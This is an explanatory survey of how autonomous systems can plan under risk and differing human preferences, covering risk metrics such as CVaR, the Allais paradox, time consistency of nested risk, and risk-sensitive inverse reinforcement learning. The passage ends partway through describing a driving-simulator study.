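# Robust planning for autonomous systems when people differ in preferences and risk tolerance

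## The planning problem and why attitudes to risk matter

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions to carry out a task, such as a self-driving car, a delivery robot, or a software agent that books travel. Planning means deciding what to do before acting. A plan is robust if its results stay acceptable when one of the designers' assumptions turns out to be wrong. Wind, ice and faulty sensors can disrupt a plan. So can uncertainty about the people it serves, because they want different things, accept different amounts of risk for a better average result, and rarely state either precisely.

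### Planning as a Markov decision process

Researchers usually write a planning problem as a Markov decision process, which has four ingredients:

- **States** describe the situation at one moment, such as a car's position and speed and the traffic around it.
- **Actions** are the things the system can do in a state, such as brake or change lane.
- **Transition probabilities** give the chance of each possible next state, for every state and action. They depend only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there (this is the "Markov" part).
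- **A reward function** scores outcomes or actions with a number that stands in for what the person wants.

A policy is a rule that tells the system what to do in every state it may meet. The standard planner searches for the policy π with the highest value of

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N} R(s_t,\pi(s_t))\right]$$

Here s_t is the state at step t, π(s_t) is the action the policy prescribes in that state, R is the reward and N is the last step. E is the average over all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Engineers often work with costs instead, which are rewards with the sign reversed.

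The formula assumes that R matches what the person wants and that the average is the right way to judge an uncertain future. Either assumption can be false even when the other is true.

### Three things the system may not know

A system may not know how the world will respond to its actions. Sometimes it knows the odds but not the result, as with a fair die. Planning is harder when it does not know the odds either. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) describes one remedy for this harder case, distributional robustness, in which the planner considers a set of probability distributions and prepares for the one with the highest average cost.

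An autonomous system may lack information about what a person wants. For example, a passenger who says "the airport, please" has not said whether saving ten minutes is worth a rougher ride. This uncertainty is about the reward function, R in the formula, and better cameras cannot reduce it because the evidence has to come from the person. Until then, the system can keep several candidate reward functions and assign a probability to each.

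People also differ from one another. Even a car that knew every passenger's wishes exactly would still have to carry families whose members disagree. More data about each person would not resolve the disagreement, so someone has to judge how much each person's wishes count. A designer who mistakes disagreement between people for uncertainty about a single person can do real harm. For example, if half the riders want a quick trip and half want a gentle one, averaging the two may produce a middling ride that neither group wants.

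### Preference is not risk attitude

A preference is what a person wants from outcomes, while a risk attitude is how the person trades a better average result against the chance of a bad one. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates the difference with a choice between two restaurants. Nate and Kate both value a meal at the fashionable Restaurant A more than twice as much as a meal at the mediocre Restaurant B. A takes no reservations, and both put their chance of getting a table there at about 50%. B does take reservations, so both are certain of a table there. Nate tries A, but Kate books B because she is more averse to risk.

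Suppose dinner at A is worth 10 to each of them, dinner at B is worth 4, and failing to get a table is worth 0. Trying A is then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average, more than the 4 from B. An assistant that maximised the average would send both of them to A, and Kate would have good reason to complain even though the assistant was right about her tastes and her odds of getting a table.

The average in that sum is an expected utility. Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome, and the expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

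$$EU=\sum_i p_i\,u_i$$

A risk-neutral person ranks actions by expected utility alone. A risk-averse person accepts lower expected utility for more certainty, and a risk-seeking person accepts it for a chance at a larger gain. Clatterbuck and colleagues use two coin tosses to show how much expected utility leaves out. One gains 10 units of utility on heads and loses 1 on tails, while the other gains 1,000,010 on heads and loses 1,000,001 on tails. Both have an expected utility of 4.5, but hardly anyone would treat them alike.

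Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that Kate's attitude to risk should be represented separately from how much she likes each restaurant. The alternative, which has a long tradition in economics, is to model risk aversion inside the utility function, so that gambling on a table has a lower utility for Kate than for Nate because she dislikes the gamble. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply with a third diner, Tate, who is risk neutral but dislikes the food at A. Tate and Kate both end up at B, and a single utility number for each restaurant can make them look identical. But if A starts taking reservations, Kate should go there and Tate should not. An assistant that had treated Kate's caution as part of her taste in food would keep booking B for her.

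Caution like Kate's is common. In lottery experiments by the economists Holt and Laury, which Clatterbuck and colleagues review, 56–81% of participants were risk averse, 13–29% risk neutral and 6–15% risk seeking. However, how well such experiments capture a person's attitude to risk is disputed.

### Four ways to put a number on a risky cost

Someone has to express Kate's caution mathematically before a planner can use it. The usual tool is a risk metric, which turns a distribution of possible outcomes, such as travel times, into one number to keep low. For example, suppose there are two routes to the same place. The fast route takes 10 minutes with probability 0.95 and 60 minutes with probability 0.05, when there is a jam. The slow route always takes 15 minutes.

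| Risk metric | Fast route | Slow route | Planner takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.5 | 15 | fast |
| Value at risk, 10% | 10 | 15 | fast |
| Average of the worst 10% (CVaR) | 35 | 15 | slow |
| Worst case | 60 | 15 | slow |

The mean, 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 60 = 12.5, is the metric in the standard formula above and corresponds to risk neutrality. Majumdar and Pavone doubt that a passenger would be happy with a car that avoids crashing *on average*.

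A plan's worst case is its worst possible outcome, however unlikely, and maximin is the rule of choosing the plan whose worst case is least bad. This rule corresponds to extreme risk aversion. Majumdar and Pavone point out that a car that had to avoid any chance of a crash would never leave the garage. *Risk-Aware Robotics*, a survey of the field by Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), criticizes planning for either the worst case or the average, using the example of a rescue robot in a disaster zone. The robot may find no acceptable path through the rubble if it plans for the worst case, and may take a path that ends the mission if it plans for the average.

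The other two metrics lie between these extremes. The 10% value at risk is the smallest cost that the outcome exceeds with a probability of at most 10%:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_{10\%}(Z)=\min\{z : P(Z>z)\le 0.10\}$$

On the fast route, the chance of exceeding 10 minutes is only 5%, so the 10% value at risk is 10 minutes. The weakness of this metric is that it marks where the bad tail begins but doesn't measure how bad the tail is. If the jam took 600 minutes instead of 60, the value at risk would still be 10 minutes.

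Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, repairs this by averaging over the tail. The worst 10% of trips on the fast route consists of the 5% with a jam, at 60 minutes, and another 5% of ordinary trips, at 10. Their average is 35. With a 600-minute jam it would be 305. Akella and colleagues give a general formula, which for the worst 10% reads

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{10\%}(Z)=\min_z\left\{z+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\,Z-z)]}{0.10}\right\}$$

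At z = 10 the expected excess is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 minutes, which gives the minimum, 10 + 2.5/0.10 = 35 minutes. People often describe CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or above the value at risk. That works for smooth distributions but fails here. The value at risk is 10 minutes and every trip takes at least that long, so the average includes every trip and comes to 12.5 minutes.

A designer can make the planner more cautious by averaging over a smaller fraction of the worst trips. The fast route averages exactly 15 minutes over its worst half of trips, the same as the slow route, so a planner that uses any smaller fraction takes the slow route. A designer can also blend two metrics, with weight w on the mean and 1 − w on the worst-10% average. The fast route then scores 12.5w + 35(1 − w), so the planner prefers it to the slow route, which scores 15, only when w exceeds about 0.89.

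These planners all treat less time on the road as better and differ only in risk attitude. The example does not show which metric a system ought to use, but Majumdar and Pavone propose axioms for choosing one.

The table also assumes that the chance of a jam is 5%. At 10%, the two routes have the same mean travel time. If the chance is known only to lie between 2% and 15%, the mean for the fast route lies between 11 and 17.5 minutes, and a planner that prepares for the least favourable odds takes the slow route even if its only aim is to minimise the average travel time. The choice of route alone may therefore not reveal whether the planner is averse to risk or uncertain about the odds.

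### The Allais choices

A designer may not be able to avoid these problems by finding the right utilities and maximising their average, because real people do not choose that way. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised two choices to show this.

| | Chance of 5 million | Chance of 1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Bet B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Bet C | 0 | 11% | 89% |
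| Bet D | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Many people choose A, the sure million, over B, but choose D, the long shot, over C. If u(5), u(1) and u(0) are the utilities of winning five million, one million and nothing, preferring A to B means that u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0). Subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0). Preferring D to C means, after subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides, that 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1). These inequalities contradict each other whatever the utilities are. A defender of expected utility can reply that winning nothing after turning down a sure million is a different and worse outcome than winning nothing in the choice between C and D. This makes the preferences consistent with expected utility, but the value of a prize then depends on the bet it came from.

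Clatterbuck and colleagues write that most people choose this way, which is a stronger claim than the experiments support. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the effect fragile. Their data include 401 members of a representative Dutch sample who faced the choices above with hypothetical prizes of millions of euros. In this group, 33.9% chose A and D, and 15.5% chose B and C, which also violates expected utility. When another 524 people played for real prizes of at most about 28 dollars, the shares fell to 18.5% and 7.1%. Blavatskyy and colleagues also found that the classic pattern is more likely when the middle prize is close to the top one, and that it tends to reverse when the riskier bet splits its probability evenly between the best and worst prizes.

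Some of the pattern may be noise. People often answer the same question differently on different days, and mistakes are more likely when two options seem nearly equal, as C and D do. The debate has centred on a close relative of the Allais choices, the common ratio effect, in which people prefer a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000 but switch when both probabilities are divided by four. In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) asked 900 participants to state what the bets were worth to them instead of choosing, and found no systematic preference of this kind. In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply that stated valuations are also a biased test. They prefer to check whether the majority choice changes between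 the two problems. By that standard, 41% of 143 earlier experiments show the effect and 7% show its reverse.

Asking the same question repeatedly is a more direct way to deal with noise. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students make each choice 11 times and recorded their response times. They inferred a preference only when the opposite preference, combined with random error, could not have produced the same answers and response times under any model in a broad family. The Allais pattern still appeared in two of three tests.

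Many people, then, depart from expected utility, and not only by accident, but no single pattern describes their departures. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 2,102 participants that varied the prizes and probabilities widely. The Allais effect appeared near Allais's own numbers but reversed across much of the remaining range. Neither expected utility nor its leading alternatives predict this combination of results. The most common individual pattern accounted for just 15% of observations. There is therefore no agreed formula for human attitudes to risk that a designer could build into a planner.

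### Six views on what to do

Researchers have proposed six broad answers, and a working system may combine several of them.

1. Learn each person's attitude to risk and plan by it, so that Kate's assistant books B and Nate's tries A.
2. Choose a plan that holds up under every reward function the person might plausibly have, without first settling which is the true one.
3. Combine the preferences of everyone the system serves into one policy, by an explicit rule for how much each person counts.
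4. Set safety limits that no preference can move, and let preferences decide only among the plans that remain.
5. Ask the person when the system is unsure and the answer could change the plan.
6. Make the system itself cautious, whatever its users' attitudes, so that its mistakes are less likely to be disastrous.

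## How a tolerance for risk enters a plan

When calculating the average cost, a planner can account for risk tolerance by adjusting the costs, so that large ones get disproportionate weight, or the probabilities, so that bad outcomes count as more likely than they are.

*Risk Awareness in HTN Planning* (Alnazer, Georgievski and Aiello, 2022) brings risk tolerance into a plan through the costs of actions. Its planner uses hierarchical task networks, which break a job into smaller tasks until the system can do each one directly. Every action has a probability distribution of costs, a utility function turns costs into values, and the planner looks for the plan with the highest expected utility. The shape of the utility function expresses the attitude to risk. For example, suppose a passenger's annoyance grows with the square of the travel time. The average annoyance is then 0.95 × 10² + 0.05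 × 60² = 275 for the fast route, with its 5% chance of a 60-minute jam, and 15² = 225 for the slow route. The planner therefore takes the slow route, even though the fast one is quicker on average.

Majumdar and Pavone warn that adjusting costs in this way can quickly turn into "cost function hacking" and make a robot behave irrationally. They prefer to leave the costs unchanged and choose a risk metric by its properties.

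### Six axioms

Majumdar and Pavone imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes a robot's owner pay a deposit before the robot goes to work. Z is the robot's uncertain cost in money, including fuel, wear and crashes. The deposit, ρ(Z), is the agency's measure of the risk. Majumdar and Pavone argue that a sensible agency would follow six rules when setting the deposit.

| Axiom | Condition | What it means for the deposit |
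|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′) | A robot that never costs more than another does not need a larger deposit |
| Translation invariance | ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c | A certain extra cost of €100 adds €100 |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(bZ) = bρ(Z) for b ≥ 0 | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit, so the choice of currency makes no difference |
| Subadditivity | ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) | Two robots together need no more than their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other does badly |
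| Comonotone additivity | If Z and Z′ rise and fall together, then ρ(Z + Z′) = ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) | Two robots that always fail together get no discount |
| Law invariance | If Z and Z′ have the same distribution, then ρ(Z) = ρ(Z′) | Only the costs and their probabilities matter, not which events bring them about |

If sunshine and rain are equally likely, law invariance means that a car incurring a cost of 1 in sunshine and 10 in rain is as risky as one with those costs reversed.

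Metrics that satisfy the first four axioms are coherent risk metrics, a class that comes from finance. Those that satisfy all six are distortion risk metrics. The mean, the worst case and CVaR all belong to this smaller class, and a theorem shows that every member of it is a weighted average of CVaRs:

$$\rho(Z)=\int_0^1 \mathrm{CVaR}_a(Z)\,\nu(da)$$

Here a is the fraction of worst outcomes that the CVaR averages over, and ν distributes a total weight of 1 over the possible fractions. For instance, a blend of the mean and the worst-10% average puts some weight on a = 1 and the rest on a = 0.1. A designer who accepts the axioms only has to choose these weights, and Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning them from how people judge risks.

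### Risk aversion as doubt about the odds

Coherent metrics have a second, equivalent form, known as the dual:

$$\rho(Z)=\max_{q\in Q}\ \mathbb{E}_q[Z]$$

Q is a set of altered probability distributions, called the risk envelope, and the planner prepares for the least favourable one, as in distributional robustness. For the worst-10% average, the envelope contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/0.10 = 10 times as likely as it was originally. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) describes this factor as a budget. On the fast route, a factor of 10 allows the chance of a jam to rise from 5% to 50%. The average is then 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10 = 35 minutes, the same as averaging the worst 10% of outcomes directly. With a fraction of 100%, the factor is 1 and the probabilities cannot change, so the result is the mean.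 As the fraction shrinks towards zero, the factor grows without limit and the result approaches the worst case.

A planner that treats the stated probabilities as exact and minimises the average loss over the worst 10% of outcomes makes the same choices as one that minimises the average loss over all outcomes but allows for any outcome being up to ten times as likely as stated.

### Where popular metrics fail

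Roboticists often measure risk as the mean cost plus a multiple of the variance. Majumdar and Pavone show a flaw in this metric using two controllers and four equally likely disturbances. Controller 1 has costs of 1, 2, 3 or 4, and controller 2 has costs of 2, 2, 3 or 4, so controller 1 is never worse and sometimes better. But the mean plus the variance is 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75 for controller 1 and 2.75 + 0.6875 = 3.4375 for controller 2. The planner therefore picks controller 2, whose higher minimum cost reduces the variance, and this violates monotonicity. The metric also violates positive homogeneity, since doubling every cost quadruples the variance, and for the same reason it violates both axioms about combining risks. Majumdar and Pavone say it satisfies only law invariance, but it also satisfies translation invariance, because a fixed extra cost raises the mean by that amount and leaves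 the variance unchanged.

Value at risk violates only subadditivity. Suppose two delivery robots each have an independent 10% chance of an accident that costs 1. The 10% value at risk of each robot is 0, because the chance of any cost is no more than 10%. The chance that at least one has an accident is 19%, so the value at risk of the pair is 1. The agency would therefore require a deposit of 1 from a single owner of both robots, but no deposit from two owners with one robot each. Akella and colleagues point out that robots often have to assess several risks jointly, which limits the use of this metric. Value at risk is better suited to yes-or-no events such as collisions, because limiting it amounts to limiting the probability of the event.

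Control engineers also use the entropic risk metric, which weights costs exponentially:

$$\rho_\theta(Z)=\frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\theta Z}\right]$$

In the entropic risk metric, a larger θ means more caution. The metric satisfies monotonicity, translation invariance and law invariance, but not the other three axioms. Doubling an uncertain cost more than doubles its entropic risk, so switching from euros to cents without rescaling θ can change the plan. The metric still has an advantage in plans with many steps.

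### Static and nested risk

A static risk assessment applies the metric once, to the total cost of the whole plan. A nested assessment applies it stage by stage, starting at the end. It turns the uncertain cost of the last stage into a single number, adds that number to the cost of the stage before, applies the metric again, and so on back to the start:

$$\rho_1\big(Z_1+\rho_2(Z_2+\dots+\rho_N(Z_N)\dots)\big)$$

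Suppose one robot makes two deliveries in a row, each with an independent 10% chance of an accident that costs 1. The total is 2 with probability 0.01, 1 with probability 0.18 and 0 with probability 0.81. The worst 10% of cases consists of the 1% with two accidents and another 9% with one, so the static figure is

$$\frac{0.01\times 2+0.09\times 1}{0.10}=1.1$$

To calculate the nested figure, the planner first finds the risk of the second delivery. This is 1, because the worst 10% of cases are exactly those with an accident. The planner then adds 1 as a fixed cost to the uncertain cost of the first delivery, and the worst-10% average of the sum is 1 + 1 = 2. This equals the cost of two accidents, which happen together once in a hundred times.

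The dual form shows where the nested metric's extra caution comes from. The static metric can make any full sequence of outcomes at most ten times as likely, which raises the chance of two accidents from 1% to 10%. The nested metric can apply a factor of ten at each delivery, which raises that chance to 100%. The gap widens as plans get longer. For ten deliveries, the static figure is about 2.85, while the nested figure is 10, the same as if an accident were certain on every delivery. The actual probability of ten accidents is one in ten billion.

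### Time inconsistency

Designers nevertheless use nesting, because a planner that uses a static assessment can choose a plan at the start and reject it halfway through. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example in which higher scores are better and the planner judges each plan by the average of its worst 10% of outcomes. The system wins 2 points with probability 0.9. Otherwise, it must choose between 0 points for certain and a gamble that wins 1 point with probability 0.9 and loses 2 with probability 0.1.

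Reaching the fork is already the worst 10% of what can happen, so the metric, when calculated from the start, is a plain average over everything beyond the fork. Taking the 0 points scores 0 and gambling scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, so the planner sets out intending to gamble. At the fork, however, the metric is recalculated over the worst 10% of what remains. For the gamble, that is a loss of 2, so the planner takes the 0 points instead.

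*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) gives the formal requirement that rules this out. If two plans have the same cost at the present stage, and one is at most as risky as the other from the next stage onwards, whatever happens in between, then that plan must also be at most as risky now. Under mild conditions, every assessment that meets this requirement has the nested form.

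Nesting also restores dynamic programming, the standard method for solving a Markov decision process. Dynamic programming starts at the last step, finds the best action in every state, and works backwards using only the values it has just computed:

$$V_t(s)=\min_a\big\{c(s,a)+\rho\big(V_{t+1}(s')\big)\big\}$$

V is the lowest achievable risk from state s onwards, c is the immediate cost and s′ is the uncertain next state. If the risk metric ρ is the mean, the recursion is the usual risk-neutral method. A nested planner replaces the mean with another metric. The recursion fails for most static metrics because the best action in a state can depend on the costs the system incurred before reaching it.

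Nesting can make a planner extremely cautious. Gagne and Dayan extend their example so that the fork also leads, through two further unlikely steps, to a loss of 5, which has a probability of one in ten thousand at the start. The nested planner accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid it, because each step passes back the full loss of 5 without reducing it for being unlikely. Gagne and Dayan also simulate an agent that gains 3 by leaving a grid on the right, loses 2 by leaving on the left and loses 15 by slipping off the bottom, with slips twice as likely on moves to the right. When the metrics consider only the worst 18% of outcomes, the nested agent gives up at the start. An agent that reapplies the static metric at every step sets off for the goal but turns back after a slip. An agent that commits to the best static plan keeps heading for the goal even when it is beside the drop, although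 it would have given up if it had started there.

A nested figure is also hard to explain. A passenger can understand "the average of the worst 10% of trips", but a worst-10% average of worst-10% averages has no such simple description. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, report that managers they spoke to felt such assessments could be "overly conservative". However, they show that nesting a metric does not always give a higher figure than applying it once. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be sent along a canal, where it always loses 4 minutes, or through a market, where it loses 10 minutes with probability 0.25 and none otherwise. The average over the worst half of cases is 4 for the canal and 5 for the market, and the nested figure is the worse of the two, 5. The static figure is (0.125 × 10 + 0.375 × 4)/0.5 = 5.5, because the worst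 half of all trips leaves out the market trips with no delay. If the limit is 5 minutes, the plan fails the static assessment, even though it would pass on either route once the robot knew which one it was on. Majumdar and Pavone describe the same kind of contradiction and recommend nesting distortion metrics for tasks with many steps, though they concede that the result is harder to interpret.

The entropic metric avoids the choice because the exponential of a sum is a product, so applying the metric stage by stage gives the same result as applying it to the total. With θ = 1, each delivery in the earlier example has a risk of about 0.159 and the two together about 0.317, whether the metric is applied statically or nested. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) cites a proof that, among law-invariant metrics that meet two basic conditions, only the entropic family is time consistent. The mean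 and the worst case are the extremes of this family. A designer who wants anything between them must therefore give up positive homogeneity, time consistency or the simple interpretation of a static figure.

### Computing a static plan

Designers who prefer the static figure need another way to compute the best plan. A popular method, which Chow and colleagues proposed in 2015, adds the current fraction to the state. In Gagne and Dayan's example, this fraction would be 10% at the start and 100% at the fork. It always lies between 0 and 1, so a computer can cover that range with a grid, and researchers believed that a fine enough grid would yield the best policy.

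Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the method can go wrong when searching for the best policy, however fine the grid, although it correctly evaluates a policy that is fixed in advance. In their counterexample, the planner maximises the average over the worst half of outcomes and starts in one of two equally likely states. In one state it receives 10 whatever it does. In the other it can take 0 for certain, or gamble on 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. Taking the 0 gives a score of 0, and gambling gives (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. The best possible score is therefore 0, but the method gives 4.

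The error comes from the order of two operations. Let q be the altered probability of the state that offers the choice, which the dual form allows to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The certain option is worth 10 − 10q, which has a minimum of 0 at q = 1. The gamble is worth the larger of 10 − 60q and 90q − 50, which has a minimum of −14 at q = 0.4. A correct calculation fixes the policy and then finds the least favourable q. The faulty method finds the q that minimises the value of the better option, as if the planner could choose its action after learning q. This gives q = 0.6, where both options are worth 4, but no policy achieves this score. Hau and colleagues list several published algorithms whose claims of optimality fail as a result, and note that the problem extends to work on motion planning for automated vehicles.

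Godbout and Durand later showed a further limit of the method. In a problem they describe, the best plans for the worst 25%, 50% and 75% of outcomes all reach the same state with the same stored fraction, but each needs a different action there. No single policy of this type can serve every tolerance, so they advise training one for each risk profile. This would be inconvenient for a car whose passengers differ in their tolerance for risk.

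A sounder method stores the cost so far instead of the fraction. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) traces it to work by Bäuerle and Ott in 2011, and Hau and colleagues confirm that their counterexample does not affect it. Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, give a simple version for plans with a fixed number of steps. For the worst-10% average, let

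$$f_z(y)=z+\frac{\max(0,\,y-z)}{0.10}$$

where y is a total cost and z is a threshold. If the cost so far is x and the next step costs c, the planner charges that step f_z(x + c) − f_z(x). These charges add up to f_z of the total, apart from the constant f_z(0), so ordinary dynamic programming can minimise their average. The planner then repeats the calculation for different values of z and keeps the best result. In the delivery example the right threshold is z = 1. A first accident adds no charge and a second adds 10, which gives 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.1, the static figure from before. The best policy needs to know only the present state and the cost so far, not the rest of the history.

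Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, extend the idea to tasks with no fixed end. Bäuerle and Ott's version gave all its feedback at the end of a task, which made learning slow and fragile, whereas the new version spreads the feedback over the steps. Muni and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot that received a penalty of 1 for each step and 10 for entering a crater. As the fraction shrank from 100% to 1%, the robot switched to a longer route with fewer craters. One run of the algorithm covered every fraction, because each fraction corresponds to a different starting value of the stored number. The method avoids the limit Godbout and Durand found, which applies to policies that store the fraction. So far, Muni and colleagues have tested it only on problems small enough to list every state in a table. *Robust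 Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses a similar construction to plan with rewards learned from people's judgments.

These methods find the best static plan, but they do not make it time consistent. The system still has to follow a plan that may look reckless to a passenger who reassesses it halfway through the trip.

### Money and injuries

Majumdar and Pavone adapted their axioms from finance and begin by assuming that all costs are in money. The axioms fit injuries less well. Positive homogeneity is reasonable when doubling every cost is like changing currency, but many people would consider one accident with ten victims more than ten times as bad as an accident with one. Subadditivity lets one robot's low costs offset another's high costs. That makes sense to the owner of a fleet, but a pedestrian with a broken leg gains nothing from another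 robot's avoiding accidents. Under law invariance, a danger to passengers counts the same as an equal danger to people in the street, because who gets hurt makes no difference.

Majumdar and Pavone concede part of this. They say monotonicity, translation invariance, positive homogeneity and law invariance should arguably hold for any robot, but they leave open whether, for some tasks, to drop the two axioms about combining risks. Their example is a humanoid that must keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target, because nobody could run those two tasks separately to compare the risks. Wang and Chapman argue more broadly in *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) that the right way to assess risk depends on the application. Their general formulation minimises one cost while keeping others within limits, each with its own metric, so a designer need not put injuries on the same scale as minutes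 or euros.

The objection is weakest against monotonicity, which doesn't require putting a price on an injury, only agreeing that a plan that does less harm in every outcome is better. Monotonicity alone rules out mean plus variance. The case for positive homogeneity and subadditivity depends much more on losses being monetary. A designer who gives up those two properties for injuries can use the entropic metric and avoid the conflict between static and nested risk. The designer must then choose θ, which sets how much worse a chance of ten injuries at once is than ten separate chances of one injury.

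## First view: learn each person's attitude to risk and plan by it

Kate likes Restaurant A much more than Restaurant B but will not gamble on getting a table. An assistant that books dinner for her acts on her behalf. Clatterbuck and colleagues call such a system a "proxy agent" if it also copies its user's attitude to risk. With an off-the-shelf tool, by contrast, the developers choose the attitude to risk or offer a short menu of settings, and users judge the tool by its results.

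### The case for a proxy

People already expect human representatives to act as their clients would. When a personal assistant answers a client's email, the recipient takes the reply as the client's own. An assistant who was much bolder or more timid than the client would misrepresent them, even if every message was useful. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that a user can take responsibility for a decision she might have made herself, but may reasonably disown one that took risks she would never have taken.

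Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a financial adviser who puts a cautious client's retirement savings into a bet that could lose everything. The bet pays off, and the client ends up slightly richer than a safe investment would have made her. If her caution was only a means of getting money, she has lost nothing. If she also cares about how much danger her savings are in, the adviser has deprived her of something she values, and an agent acting for her should take risks as she would. Clatterbuck and colleagues see a reason to defer to her even in the first case, because overriding someone's way of pursuing her own ends without her consent is paternalistic.

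The argument is strongest when only the user bears the consequences and reasonable people differ about how much risk to take. The agent has to adopt some attitude to risk, and nobody has a better claim to choose it than the person who will live with the result.

Deferring to the user is harder when her attitudes conflict. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab in which $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grows to $389,519 in a conservative portfolio and $892,028 in an aggressive one. The largest loss along the way is 14% for the first and 44% for the second. A client who dreads both a bad year and a poor retirement has a reason to choose each portfolio. Some attitudes are unreasonable. Clatterbuck and colleagues say that no car should adopt the tastes of a driver who likes to go 30 miles per hour over the limit, and they discuss a version of the proxy with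 guardrails.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Few people could say what fraction of worst outcomes they want a planner to average over, so researchers try to infer attitudes to risk from behaviour. Their usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward or cost function that would make the observed behaviour sensible, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inferring a cost function has an advantage over copying a person's actions because the function also applies to situations the person has never faced.

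The cost is typically a weighted sum of features:

$$C=\sum_h c_h\,\phi_h$$

For a driver, the features φ might measure the distance to the car in front and the smoothness of the ride. The weights c are unknown. Since nobody chooses perfectly, the method assumes only that cheaper actions are more likely:

$$P(u)=\frac{e^{-k\,\mathbb{E}[C(u)]}}{\sum_{u'}e^{-k\,\mathbb{E}[C(u')]}}$$

Here u is an action and k measures how reliably the person picks the best one. At k = 0 the choice is random, and when k is large the person almost always picks the best action. The computer searches for the weights that make the observed actions most probable.

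This formula uses an average, which assumes risk neutrality. Suppose a risk-neutral learner sees Kate book B, worth 4 to her, instead of taking a 50% chance of getting a table at A. It will conclude that A is worth less than 8 to her, though A is actually worth 10. It would then send her to a third restaurant worth 9, even when A had a table available.

### Learning costs and caution together

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte, Majumdar, Pavone and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumption that people are risk-neutral. Its method has four steps.

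1. Write the cost as a weighted sum of features, with unknown weights that are at least zero and add up to 1. Only the relative sizes matter, because doubling every cost leaves the person's choices unchanged.
2. Replace the average cost with a coherent risk metric in its dual form, with an unknown set Q of altered probabilities. Q can be anything from the true probabilities alone (risk neutrality) to every possible distribution (planning for the worst case).
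3. Assume that the chance of an action falls exponentially with its risk-adjusted cost. For plans with several stages, calculate that cost backwards from the last stage, as in a nested assessment.
4. Adjust the weights and the boundaries of Q together, in small steps, until the observed actions are as probable as the model can make them.

The last step has to fit a person's costs and attitude to risk together because either can explain the same action. Suppose the ideal gap behind another car is 6 car lengths if that car brakes and 2 if it does not, and the cost is the squared distance from the ideal. With a 30% chance of braking, a risk-neutral driver keeps a gap of 3.2 lengths. A cautious driver who plans for the worst case among chances from 30% to 45% keeps 3.8. A risk-neutral driver who minds a wrong gap about 1.9 times as much when the other car brakes also keeps 3.8, so a single observation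 cannot distinguish these two drivers.

For single decisions with a known cost function, Singh and colleagues have a method with a stronger guarantee. It starts with every possible distribution and uses each observed choice to rule some out. They prove that its predictions match the person's choices exactly if there are unlimited error-free examples covering every situation and the costs have a suitable shape. They have no such proof for the multi-stage method, which they needed for driving.

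### The driving study

Singh and colleagues tested the multi-stage method on ten people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each participant followed an "erratic driver" as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car did nothing, accelerated or braked (30% probability each), or changed lane (10%). The researchers described the four manoeuvres to the participants but not their probabilities. After about a minute of practice, each person drove for a minute to train the model and another minute to test it.

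The model had six cost weights, for things such as getting too close, falling behind and jerky acceleration. It described Q with lower and upper limits on the probability of each manoeuvre. Singh and colleagues compared its predictions with those of a risk-neutral model that used the true probabilities.

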